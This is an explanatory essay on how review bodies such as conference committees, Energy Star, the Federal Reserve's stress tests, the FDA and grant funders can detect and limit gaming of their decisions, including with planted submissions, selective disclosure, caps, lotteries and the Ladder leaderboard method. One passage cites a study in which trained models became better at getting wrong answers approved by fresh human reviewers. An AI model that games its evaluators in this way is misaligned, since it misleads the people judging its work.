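Reviewers also give different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines accepted papers from the 2021 experiment and finds that only about a third of the points one committee's reviewers made also appeared in the other committee's reviews. Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each comparison involves reviewers with different standards, so the true level of agreement is probably somewhat higher.

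If submitters have learned to please the usual panel, that panel should accept most of the papers on which it and another panel disagree. In 2021, two committees disagreed on 203 papers, of which one accepted 107 and the other accepted 96. Luck easily explains that difference, since significance at the 5% level would have required a result of at least 116 to 87.

If the panels disagree on 23% of bids for ordinary reasons, an office needs about 180 bids, each reviewed twice, to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between the panels' approval rates (7.84 × 0.23 / 0.10²). Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 720 bids.

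Even a real gap may only mean that the fresh reviewers are stricter or know less about the subject. The office can check this by giving both panels older bids they haven't seen, written before submitters could have learned much. If the gap is the same for old and new bids, it probably comes from differences between the reviewers. If it exists only for new bids, gaming becomes a more likely explanation. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 360 bids of each kind, more than many offices receive in a year.

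Submitters should not know which submissions are in the comparison. NeurIPS told authors that their papers had been duplicated before sending them their reviews. The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers and 25.8% of the rest, and NeurIPS acknowledges that a change in authors' behaviour may explain the difference.

The absence of a gap doesn't rule out gaming either. In the study by Wen and colleagues, all the reviewers who judged the trained models were fresh, since the models had never learned from their decisions. These reviewers still approved more of the wrong answers after the training. Fresh reviewers can reveal that submitters have learned one panel's preferences, but not that submitters have learned to exploit weaknesses most people share.

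Using an AI model as the fresh reviewer would be cheaper, but consistency among AI reviewers is easy to mistake for independent judgment. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI review committees can agree with one another much more than human committees do, especially when their models come from the same family. A submitter may also have practised on a model closely related to the office's "fresh" one.

### Planted submissions

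A planted submission is a test submission of known quality, sent in to measure how well the review works. Of the four measurements, only this one gives the false-pass rate directly.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used this method on Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not responded about the other 3 when the test ended.

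The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said its energy figures were plausible and probably nobody had read the description. The website picture of an approved air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor passed within 30 minutes. Officials questioned the figures for a dehumidifier, which was 20% more efficient than any similar product on their list, but approved it when the fake company confirmed the numbers by email.

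All 20 products met the criteria on paper, so reviewers who read only the paperwork had little reason to reject them. Both rejections came from outside checks. For a ventilating fan, officials contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested it and learned that no such test had taken place there. The programme required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products, and for one of those, the air cleaner, officials accepted the company's word.

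The 15 approvals don't show how many real Energy Star products made false claims. According to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, an official replied that the fake certifications were no problem for consumers because the products did not exist. That doesn't answer the test's finding, since a real company could have gotten false claims approved the same way. The agencies' better reply was that they also tested some products already on sale, and GAO did not examine those tests.

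The approval rate also depended on which products the investigators chose to submit. In *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, Graham quotes one of them as saying that they began with fairly common products and moved on to odder ones when those passed. This is a good way to find out whether anyone is reading the submissions, but it doesn't give a rate that the programme could compare with next year's.

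Other GAO tests have the same limitation. GAO's *HUBZone Program* (2008) describes a test of a federal program that helps small firms in poor areas win government contracts. The program certified all four of GAO's fake firms. For a 2010 follow-up, *Small Business Administration*, investigators applied for four more. The program certified three, including one that gave the Alamo, a historic landmark in San Antonio, as its address, according to Government Executive's *Phony firm at historic landmark makes the cut for small biz program* (2010). Four firms per test are too few to show whether the program had improved.

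More recently, investigators applied for health insurance subsidies for fictitious people. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the government approved all four applicants for 2024, and that 18 of the 20 for 2025 still had coverage that September. GAO warns that the results illustrate a risk but can't be generalized to real enrollees.

To detect a change, an office needs many more planted submissions. For a rise in the false-pass rate from 10% to 30%, the usual formula gives

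n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² = 58.8

The office therefore needs about 59 planted submissions in each period. It would expect to approve about 6 of them in the first period and 18 in the second.

| Rise in the false-pass rate | Planted submissions needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 196 |
| 10% to 30% | 59 |
| 10% to 50% | 17 |

An office that receives 500 bids a year could probably manage 59 planted ones, but an office that receives 60 would nearly double its reviewers' work. Small offices with similar reviews could run the test together. Bids are harder to fake than product forms when reviewers know most of the firms in the area. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. If a planted bid passes, the office must withdraw it before a real bidder loses a contract to it.

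The most serious mistake would be to plant only the same bad bids every year. If submitters get better at making weak bids look strong, the office's old planted bids will still look weak. Its measured false-pass rate could stay at 10% while the real one climbed to 50%. An office needs one fixed set of planted bids, to show whether its reviewers have changed, and another set that it rewrites each year using the tools and information submitters now have. It should also plant some good bids, because a panel that rejected everything would have a false-pass rate of zero.

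### Reading the results together

The measurements are more informative in combination, because different problems produce different patterns:

| What has changed | Results of approved bids | Usual panel's approval rate compared with fresh reviewers' | Old planted bids | Updated planted bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weak firms apply | Worse | No change | No change | No change |
| The usual reviewers become more lenient | Worse | Rises | More pass | More pass |
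| Submitters learn the usual panel's preferences | Worse | Rises | No change | More pass |
| Submitters get better at persuading reviewers in general | Worse | No change | No change | More pass |

Results get worse in every row, so a decline is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause. An office with little money can start by tracking results, which it should be recording anyway, and pay for planted bids if results get worse. If its contracts last for years, it should use planted bids without waiting for the results.

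The table omits clustering because it is useful only where submitters can control a number. It also omits two other signs that gatekeepers often notice first, because they aren't evidence of gaming. One is a surge in submissions, which may only mean that applying has become easier. Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold over that period, but disagreement showed no robust trend. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the estimates show no sign that growth alone made decisions much noisier.

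The other is AI-written text. A capable contractor may use AI to describe its work because its engineers write badly, and a weak one may hire a human consultant to write a persuasive bid. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag the capable contractor and pass the weak one.

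## Deciding what to tell submitters

An office that finds signs of gaming may want to say less about how it decides. Secrecy keeps a weak firm from fitting its bid to the rules, but it may also cause a capable firm to fail because it never learned what the office wanted to see. The road office could publish its criteria, their weights, its reasons for each decision, or its whole archive of decisions. For each, it has to judge whether publishing would help an honest newcomer more than a system that mines the record.

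### Criteria

Suppose approval is worth €10,000 to a firm, and the office doesn't say what it gives credit for. If the firm thinks any particular addition to its bid has a 10% chance of turning a rejection into an approval, each addition is worth €1,000. It then makes sense for the firm to spend €100 copying a list of risks from another bid, but not €2,000 on a survey of the roads. Secret criteria therefore discourage expensive, honest work and do little to stop cheap tricks. If the office announces that it requires a survey, a capable firm has good reason to pay for one. Newcomers gain most from the announcement, because established bidders have probably already worked out that a survey is required.

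Deciding whether to tell submitters exactly what the office will check is harder. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares this to telling drivers where the police are. If police are few and fines are low, drivers who don't know the locations will speed everywhere, so announcing them at least slows traffic on those roads. If police are plentiful or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey the limit everywhere.

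The same reasoning applies to an inspector who checks 20 of a contractor's 1,000 stretches of road. Suppose the contractor saves €1,000 for each stretch it neglects and pays a fine for each neglected stretch the inspector finds.

| Fine | Expected fine per neglected stretch if the 20 are secret | Stretches maintained if the 20 are secret | Stretches maintained if the office announces the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
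| €20,000 | €400 | 0 | 20 |
| €60,000 | €1,200 | 1,000 | 20 |

Secrecy works only when the fine is above €50,000. The calculation assumes the contractor knows the odds and cares only about money. Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools, where students who find learning difficult learn more if they know what the exam will cover, and stronger students learn more if they don't. A procurement office has both kinds of bidder and usually has to tell them all the same thing.

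### Weights

An office can publish its criteria without revealing how much each one counts. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer examine this vagueness in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the worker knows the weights, they put disproportionate effort into the easier task. Uncertainty about the weights leads to more balanced effort but exposes the worker to more risk. Vagueness is more likely to be the better choice when the employer needs both tasks done well, the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

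To see why these conditions matter, suppose a bid consists of a traffic plan and a drainage plan, and a firm has ten days to write it. Each day adds 5 points to the traffic plan or 4 to the drainage plan. If the office averages the two scores and the pass mark is 18, the firm can pass with a good traffic plan and no drainage plan. Now suppose the office will score only one plan, which it picks by tossing a coin after the deadline. The firm can score 18 on both plans with 8.1 days of work, so it writes both.

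With a pass mark of 24, however, the bidder would need 10.8 days to write two good enough plans, so it puts all its effort into one and passes half the time. A very selective office that is vague about its weights may therefore get bids that gamble on one section instead of covering everything.

If the office tosses the coin again for every round of bids, vendors can't use its past decisions to predict the next toss. An ordinary secret, such as a fixed set of weights, is less secure because it affects every decision, so a vendor who sees enough decisions can estimate it.

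An office can also reveal part of its rule. Cohen and colleagues, whose work on applicants with uncertain beliefs came up earlier, prove that truthful but incomplete information can make a gatekeeper's decisions more accurate than either silence or full disclosure. For example, suppose a capable firm's bid would score 55 and a weak firm's 51, and that either firm can buy extra points through better presentation. Approval is again worth €10,000. Both firms believe that the pass mark is equally likely to be 50, 60, 62 or 70, and it is actually 60. If each firm does whatever gives it the highest expected profit, these firms pass:

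| Cost of each extra point | Office says nothing | Office says "60 or 62" | Office says "60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | Neither | Capable firm only | Both |
| €500 | Capable firm only | Both | Both |
| €100 | Both | Both | Both |

At €1,000 a point, the capable firm will buy seven points once it has the hint, and reach 62. The weak firm would need eleven points to be sure of passing, which would cost more than the approval is worth. Partial disclosure helps the capable firm more because that firm starts closer to the pass mark. If weak firms started just as close, or could buy points more cheaply, the advantage would disappear.

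The lower rows show the effect of AI making presentation cheaper. At €500 a point, the office does best by saying nothing, and at €100 its disclosure policy makes no difference. A level of openness that was right for an office some years ago may therefore no longer be right.

Hiding the rule can also hurt qualified applicants who are still adapting to an old one, as in Shao, Xie and Yang's model. A newcomer relying on a consultant's outdated advice is in the same position.

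### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, spent years deciding how much to reveal about its annual stress test. The test estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps set how much capital each bank must hold. In the 2026 test, 32 banks face a hypothetical recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed has long published such scenarios in advance. From 2019 it also described the structure of its models and listed their key variables, but it withheld many of the details.

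*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) describes the choice the Fed faces. If it reveals too much, banks may game the test, and if it reveals too little, they may not understand its concerns and so be unprepared for a crisis. The paper also offers a reason most banks pass: a regulator that chooses the right amount of secrecy can get banks to take suitable risks without having to fail many of them.

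The best-known formal treatment is *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams. In their model, banks game the test if it is revealed, but secrecy can make them avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. Suppose a new type of loan earns a bank €1 million if it passes the test and costs the bank €3 million if it doesn't. The bank will make the loan only if it thinks the chance of passing is above 75%. If the chance is 70%, secrecy prevents all such loans, including the 70% that the regulator would have accepted.

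Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can solve this problem by making the test easier, which in the example would mean accepting a few more of the loans. But an easier test has its own drawbacks, and some disclosure may still be better, such as when banks are very willing to take risks or when a shortage of capital does little damage. A procurement office whose bidders never propose new methods may have the same problem, since a firm that can't tell how reviewers will react has good reason to copy last year's winner.

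In October 2025, the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), released with them, proposed publishing full documentation every year and inviting comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. The Fed expected outside criticism to improve the models, banks to plan their capital better, and investors to judge banks' risks more accurately. In a Federal Reserve (2025) statement, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, also argued on grounds of fairness that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". She added that the Fed had committed to more openness to avoid litigation.

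Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expects them to adopt temporary hedges that reduce their losses in the test but that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks make the same changes, the whole system is exposed to the same errors in the models, much as happened with the securities that issuers designed using S&P's published rating software. Banks will also have less reason to develop good risk models of their own.

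According to Barr, the proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but doesn't try to estimate its effect on capital. That is a serious gap in the case for openness, although Barr's warnings are predictions too. His most practical point is that the Fed can't take the information back. If disclosure proves to be a mistake, the published models will remain useful to banks until the Fed changes them substantially.

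Some of Barr's objections concern public consultation rather than disclosure itself. He expects banks to complain about models that require too much capital and say nothing about those that require too little, so revisions would gradually weaken the test. His earlier dissent, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025), describes the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator took more than five years to get its models through public comment and then never updated them, and the tests missed the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis. Where the law allows, a gatekeeper could avoid this problem by publishing its model without consulting on every change.

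In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had warned about. The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Banks with large trading businesses will now face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make preparing for one particular shock less useful.

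The timing of disclosure can also limit gaming. The 2025 proposal moved the date of the balance sheets used in the test from December 31 to September 30, so that the Fed would publish its draft scenarios after those balance sheets were final. Banks could then criticize a scenario but could no longer rearrange that year's balance sheet to suit it. The road office could do the same by publishing its criteria and approximate weights before the deadline and its detailed scoring guide afterwards. The guide would still help firms with their next bid, unless the details changed each time.

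### Reasons for each decision

The law requires many public offices to give reasons for a rejection. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency that denies a written application to briefly state its grounds. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, an authority must give a rejected bidder its reasons within 15 days of a request. A bidder whose tender was admissible can also ask who won and what advantages the winning tender had. The directive also normally requires authorities to state the weights of their criteria in advance, though they can give a range.

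These duties exist because a firm can't challenge a mistaken decision, or correct a real fault, if nobody tells it what went wrong. But they don't require full disclosure. The EU directive lets an authority withhold information that might harm fair competition, and US procurement law entitles losing bidders to a debriefing but forbids point-by-point comparisons with other offers. Neither duty requires an office to publish every applicant's letter.

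The reasons in a decision letter help a newcomer a great deal, because a newcomer has little else to learn from. They help a vendor more in total, because it can read the letters sent to all its clients. Replacing the reasons with stock phrases would reduce what both can learn, but it would hurt the newcomer more, because the vendor could still compare thousands of verdicts.

The office has more control over what its reasons emphasize. Suppose a bid doesn't show who will supervise night work. If the office calls the staffing section "unconvincing" in its letter, the firm's natural response is to have an AI system make it more convincing. If the office writes instead that reviewers couldn't tell who would supervise night work, a firm that employs a supervisor can answer in one line. A firm without one has to hire somebody or make a false statement that the office can check. The second reason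 helps an honest firm more and is less likely to encourage firms to polish the text.

### The archive of US drug rejections

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs in the United States, has experimented with publishing the archive itself. When it can't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that describes the problems and may recommend how to fix them. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters from 2020 to 2024, all about drugs it had since approved.

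Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that most of the letters were already public. The FDA had published them in the approval files of individual drugs, and has now put them in one database. This helps a company interested in a single drug only a little, but it is much more useful to a system that looks for patterns, particularly because FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page offers the data in a machine-readable format.

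In September 2025, the FDA added 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leaves the companies' names in.

The FDA gave two main reasons for this policy. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said drug developers had been "playing a guessing game", and the agency argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody shared the lessons. Companies also gave the public a selective account of their rejections. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026), a column by an advocate of disclosure, describes a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for rejection, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them.

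That is about 11 reasons per letter. *FDA complete response letters dataset*, a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs to using the letters as data, reports that the database held 458 letters by August 2026. If those letters are typical, they gave about 5,200 reasons before redaction, far more information than 458 bare rejections would provide.

Software can now search these letters for objections that a new application might face. A vendor's claim that its tool predicts the FDA's objections is unproven until someone tests it, so a buyer should ask for results on letters that the FDA issued after the vendor built the tool. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that the tool makes a drug safer or more likely to be approved.

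The clearest early effect is on what companies tell investors. Analysts told BioSpace that companies have become more open about rejections (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*), though one of them, Ritu Baral, called this a personal impression and had seen no formal study. Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. The consultant Steven Grossman expects companies to write their applications differently, and the FDA its letters, now that both know the letters will become public.

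If applications change in response to the FDA's archive of old letters, they could be better or could just be tailored to the agency's objections. If the archive works as the agency hopes, new applications should contain fewer of the faults that the letters describe, and the approved drugs should do at least as well in use as those approved earlier. Fewer objections alone wouldn't show that the applications had improved, because gaming could also reduce objections.

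The drug industry's main complaint has been about competitors. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* reports that a law firm petitioned the FDA in April 2026 on behalf of an unnamed drugmaker, arguing that one published letter had given rivals a "roadmap" to approval. For the regulator, a roadmap is welcome if it leads rivals to run better trials. But companies may share less with a regulator if they expect it to publish their problems. The petitioner wanted the FDA to warn companies before publishing their letters and give them ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*.

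The policy also has a legal weakness. An FDA regulation generally forbids the agency to reveal that an unapproved application exists unless that is already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected*). The FDA stopped posting letters in April 2026. In July it confirmed the pause, posted 14 more letters within days, and then told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over (*FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters*). It planned to propose a rule in October to clarify its commissioner's power to publish letters, according to Regulatory Focus (*FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). On November 12, Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Anyone who has already downloaded the letters can keep using them whatever the FDA decides, just as banks can keep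 using the Fed's models.

One compromise is the European Medicines Agency's practice of writing up its refusals as narrative reports instead of releasing the letters it sends to companies. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes a proposal for the FDA to add short, neutral summaries and set deadlines for publication. A procurement office could publish a yearly summary of its most common reasons for rejection. That would give newcomers most of what they need and give a vendor far fewer examples than the full archive would.

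A full archive is probably also riskier for a procurement office than for the FDA. If the FDA's letters show that it wants another clinical trial, a company still has to run the trial, but an AI system can write a longer list of risks in seconds if the road office's letters show that it wants one.

### Who already knows

Keeping criteria secret gives an advantage to submitters who can learn them in other ways. A large firm can study its many past rejection letters, and a consultant who used to work for the office remembers how its reviewers think. A large vendor that pools its customers' results widens the gap, since it can learn in days what would take a single firm decades. Its customers will soon know about a secret criterion that an independent newcomer has no way to learn.

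This is a strong objection to secrecy in an office that decides thousands of similar cases. It is much weaker for the Fed, which tests about 30 banks a year with 21 models that interact. Even large banks with many years of results couldn't easily recover the coefficients from so few cases, so publishing the coefficients gave banks information they probably couldn't have obtained otherwise. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest where decisions are few and complicated and a wrong approval does great harm.

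Before the road office withholds something, it can estimate how long a vendor would need to learn it. If a vendor would need only a few weeks, the office might as well publish it so that newcomers know it too. The secrets most worth keeping are those that past decisions can't reveal, such as which bidders' references the office will call this year, provided it really chooses them at random.

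## Limiting how often and how precisely reviewers can be tested

An office can limit how many submissions it accepts and how much its replies reveal. Many offices are considering such limits because they already receive more submissions than they can read. In October 2026, Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said that the department used to get "maybe 10 responses" to a request for information or proposals and now gets 500. He blamed chatbots, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*.

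These are one official's round numbers, but even an increase close to that would change a review. Reviewers who used to spend four hours on each of 10 responses would have less than five minutes for each of 500. If only 15 of the 500 came from capable firms, a panel as accurate as the road office's original one would approve about 14 good responses and 49 bad ones.

Research funders report smaller increases. *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds* (Smith, 2026) describes an Elsevier analysis that cites a European study and puts average growth in grant applications since 2022 at 57%. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier. AI probably explains only part of this increase, because the ERC also opened the grants to people who had just finished their doctorates and to those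 up to ten years past them. Mari Moora, a former ERC panel member, considers AI a major cause and saw no rise in average quality, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. Conferences have the same problem, with submissions to ICLR growing 24-fold.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in requests to AI. In 87% of them, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to each one, and some began before ChatGPT existed.

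Most of the cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, though that doesn't mean most were entitled to what they asked for. In German social courts, for example, more people now contest the denial of a claim, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of success have risen. Still, any limit on submissions will mostly affect people who aren't trying to game the review.

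### Caps

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, counting resubmissions but not applications for training and conference grants, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025).

Under a cap of six decisions a year, a researcher who needed 270 decisions to learn the effect of one feature would take 45 years to collect them. But if 45 researchers use the same vendor, the vendor can collect 270 in one year without anyone exceeding the cap. A cap may even make the vendor's record more valuable, because each applicant has fewer chances to learn alone.

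The cap hasn't stopped the growth in applications either. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round, with some deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640, also set with the cap in force. A cap of six doesn't restrict researchers who have gone from one application a year to three, though the total might have been higher without it. NIH doesn't say that AI caused the increase.

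Other funders limit how many applications each employer can submit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, let each research organization lead only one application for a recent doctoral training award. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) notes that such limits are more common than limits on individuals, and that they shift selection to universities, which may be worse at it. The limits could also encourage gaming, because a university that chooses one proposal out of 20 will want the one most likely to win, and its internal panel can become a practice reviewer.

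A cap on the number of submissions also doesn't limit their length. One German court received letters of more than 4,000 pages, so an office may need a word limit as well. A cap works only if the office can tell applicants apart, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services.

To limit pooling, an office has to deal with the intermediary. Dutch local governments received a surge of objections to property valuations, many through companies that earned fees from the process. A reform stopped such companies from collecting fees on certain types of requests. A procurement office rarely has that power, but it can track each vendor's share of the bids it receives.

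### Fees and waiting periods

A fee discourages bad submissions more than good ones as long as bad ones rarely pass the review. Suppose again that approval is worth €10,000 to a firm. With a 90% chance of approval, a capable firm expects €9,000 from a bid, and with a 10% chance, a weak firm expects €1,000. A fee of €1,500 therefore deters only the weak firm. If weak firms learn enough to pass half the time, they expect €5,000, and the fee no longer deters them.

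Governments can introduce fees quickly, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. However, fees deter poor applicants with good claims, and many jurisdictions forbid them for welfare applications. Some private programmes have fewer such constraints. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency project that pays researchers for finding security flaws. Since October, researchers have had to destroy one unit of the currency SOL for each report they want considered, even if someone else has already reported the same flaw.

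A waiting period after a rejection interrupts the cycle of rewriting and resubmission, but it also delays applicants who have corrected a real fault. In spring 2026, the ERC planned a longer wait for applicants with low scores, but it kept its existing rules for 2027 after researchers objected.

During a waiting period, an applicant can still try drafts on an AI practice reviewer, and a vendor can still learn from its other clients. Waiting periods are therefore better at saving reviewers' time than at keeping their preferences hard to learn.

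### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Assigning reviewers at random makes pooled decisions less useful to vendors. Suppose one reviewer decides each bid, and a detailed list of risks raises the approval rate from 20% to 35% with one reviewer in five but makes no difference to the others. If a vendor knows which reviewer will read a bid, it can learn that reviewer's preference from 270 decisions and use it every time. If the office assigns reviewers at random and doesn't reveal who decided what, the list raises the overall rate only from 20% to 23%. Detecting that increase takes about 5,900 decisions, and the vendor gains only three percentage points by using the list.

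The protection disappears if rejection letters include the reviewer's name. It also doesn't cover weaknesses that most reviewers share, such as trust in a confident argument. Random assignment needs a large pool of reviewers who are all qualified to judge any bid, which a small or specialized office may not have. UKRI (2026) plans to use distributed peer review more, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This provides many new reviewers each round, but they are also competitors who get to read other people's proposals.

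A lottery among acceptable proposals reduces the reward for extra polish. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, considers 40 acceptable and can pay for 10. Ranking the 40 gives every applicant a reason to keep polishing, while drawing lots gives each a 25% chance however much they polish beyond the acceptable level. The funder may lose little accuracy, since the NeurIPS committees' choices for special presentations suggest that panels are bad at ranking the best work.

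But the lottery makes passing the threshold more important, because a weak proposal that passes has the same chance of winning as the best one. In simulations of science funding by Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, lotteries reduced false findings when only proposals with rigorous methods could enter. A lottery also needs a cap on entries per applicant, since someone with ten acceptable proposals and a 25% chance for each would have a 94% chance of winning at least once.

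A lottery slows learning only if applicants don't find out whether they reached the draw. If the funder announces only the winners and half of the acceptable proposals win, the approval rates of 20% and 35% become 10% and 17.5%, and a vendor needs about 650 decisions instead of 270 to tell the two rates apart. If the funder tells applicants whether they qualified, as many would think fair, the vendor needs only 270 again.

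Adding randomness to every verdict does more harm than good. If the road office reversed one verdict in ten at random, a vendor with 10,000 decisions a year would need 17 days instead of 10 to learn the effect of the list of risks, but the share of good bids among those approved would fall from 79% to 66%.

Randomizing only near the pass mark, where reviewers are least sure, is less harmful. Suppose the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70, instead of jumping from zero to 100% at 60. Each extra point then adds five percentage points to the chance of approval, worth €500 if approval is worth €10,000. Firms that would have to spend more than €500 on presentation for each extra point have no reason to. But if AI cuts that cost to €100, every firm in this range will keep spending until it reaches 70. The office would also have to explain to a rejected firm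 why another firm with the same score won, and many public offices couldn't legally do that.

### Announcing only clear improvements

An office that gives scores can make them less precise. In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop releasing applications' final scores and percentiles and report only three categories. The top quarter would be "most competitive", the next quarter "competitive" and the rest "not discussed". The categories carry 1.5 bits of information per application. Applicants would still receive written critiques and scores on individual criteria, which are more useful than a final score for deciding what to change.

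Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) warns that applicants would find it harder to judge whether to resubmit. NIH staff would also see only the category, which would leave more room for politics in funding decisions. Hiding the final score only from applicants would slow learning just as much without this second drawback.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a more careful method. It studies machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit answers to test questions and a public leaderboard shows how many are right. The organizer keeps the correct answers secret, but repeated scores can reveal them. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. If an entrant changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is right; if the score falls, the old one was. After testing all 100 answers this way, the entrant can get full marks without getting any better at answering new questions.

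Random guesses can have a similar effect on a much larger test. Blum and Hardt simulated an entrant who repeatedly submitted random answers to 4,000 questions, kept the sets that scored above half, and combined them by majority vote on each question. By a standard approximation, 1,000 submissions would raise the entrant's public score to about 61%, but the score on new questions would stay at 50%.

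The Ladder limits this by changing what the organizer announces:

1. The organizer scores each new entry privately.
2. It compares the result with the entrant's best announced score.
3. If the new entry is better by more than a fixed margin, the organizer announces its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

With a margin of two points, an entrant might see the following:

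| Entry | Actual score on the test | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 70 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 74 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 74 |

The entrant can't tell that the second entry was slightly better than the third, so they can't use lucky gains or the effect of changing a single answer to guide later entries. Small real improvements still count once they add up to more than the margin. With a two-point margin, the announced score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries someone submits.

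Suppose an entrant makes k submissions to a test with n questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder then keeps the error in the announced best score to at most the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). With ordinary scores, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can therefore multiply the ordinary error by 10, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26%. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes eight times as many questions.

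A practical version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one so far. If the two entries give different answers to 10% of a test's 3,600 questions, the new one needs about 19 more correct answers to count as an improvement. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real competition with 200 teams. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the method does little harm to honest entrants, but because entrants had barely overfitted to that test, it doesn't show how much gaming the method prevents in practice.

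The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each entrant uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor that shares results among 45 clients is like an entrant with 45 accounts, so an office would need up to 45 times as many test questions. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding the one-account assumption by applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each entrant.

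The road office could use the Ladder if it tested bidders' software on a hidden set of examples. For written bids, the margin would have to be wide enough to cover ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Where the law requires written reasons, those reasons would probably reveal more than the withheld score would have.

### Private tests before a public vote

Limits on public scores do little if some submitters can test in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem at Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by people's votes. A few companies could test several versions of a model there before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

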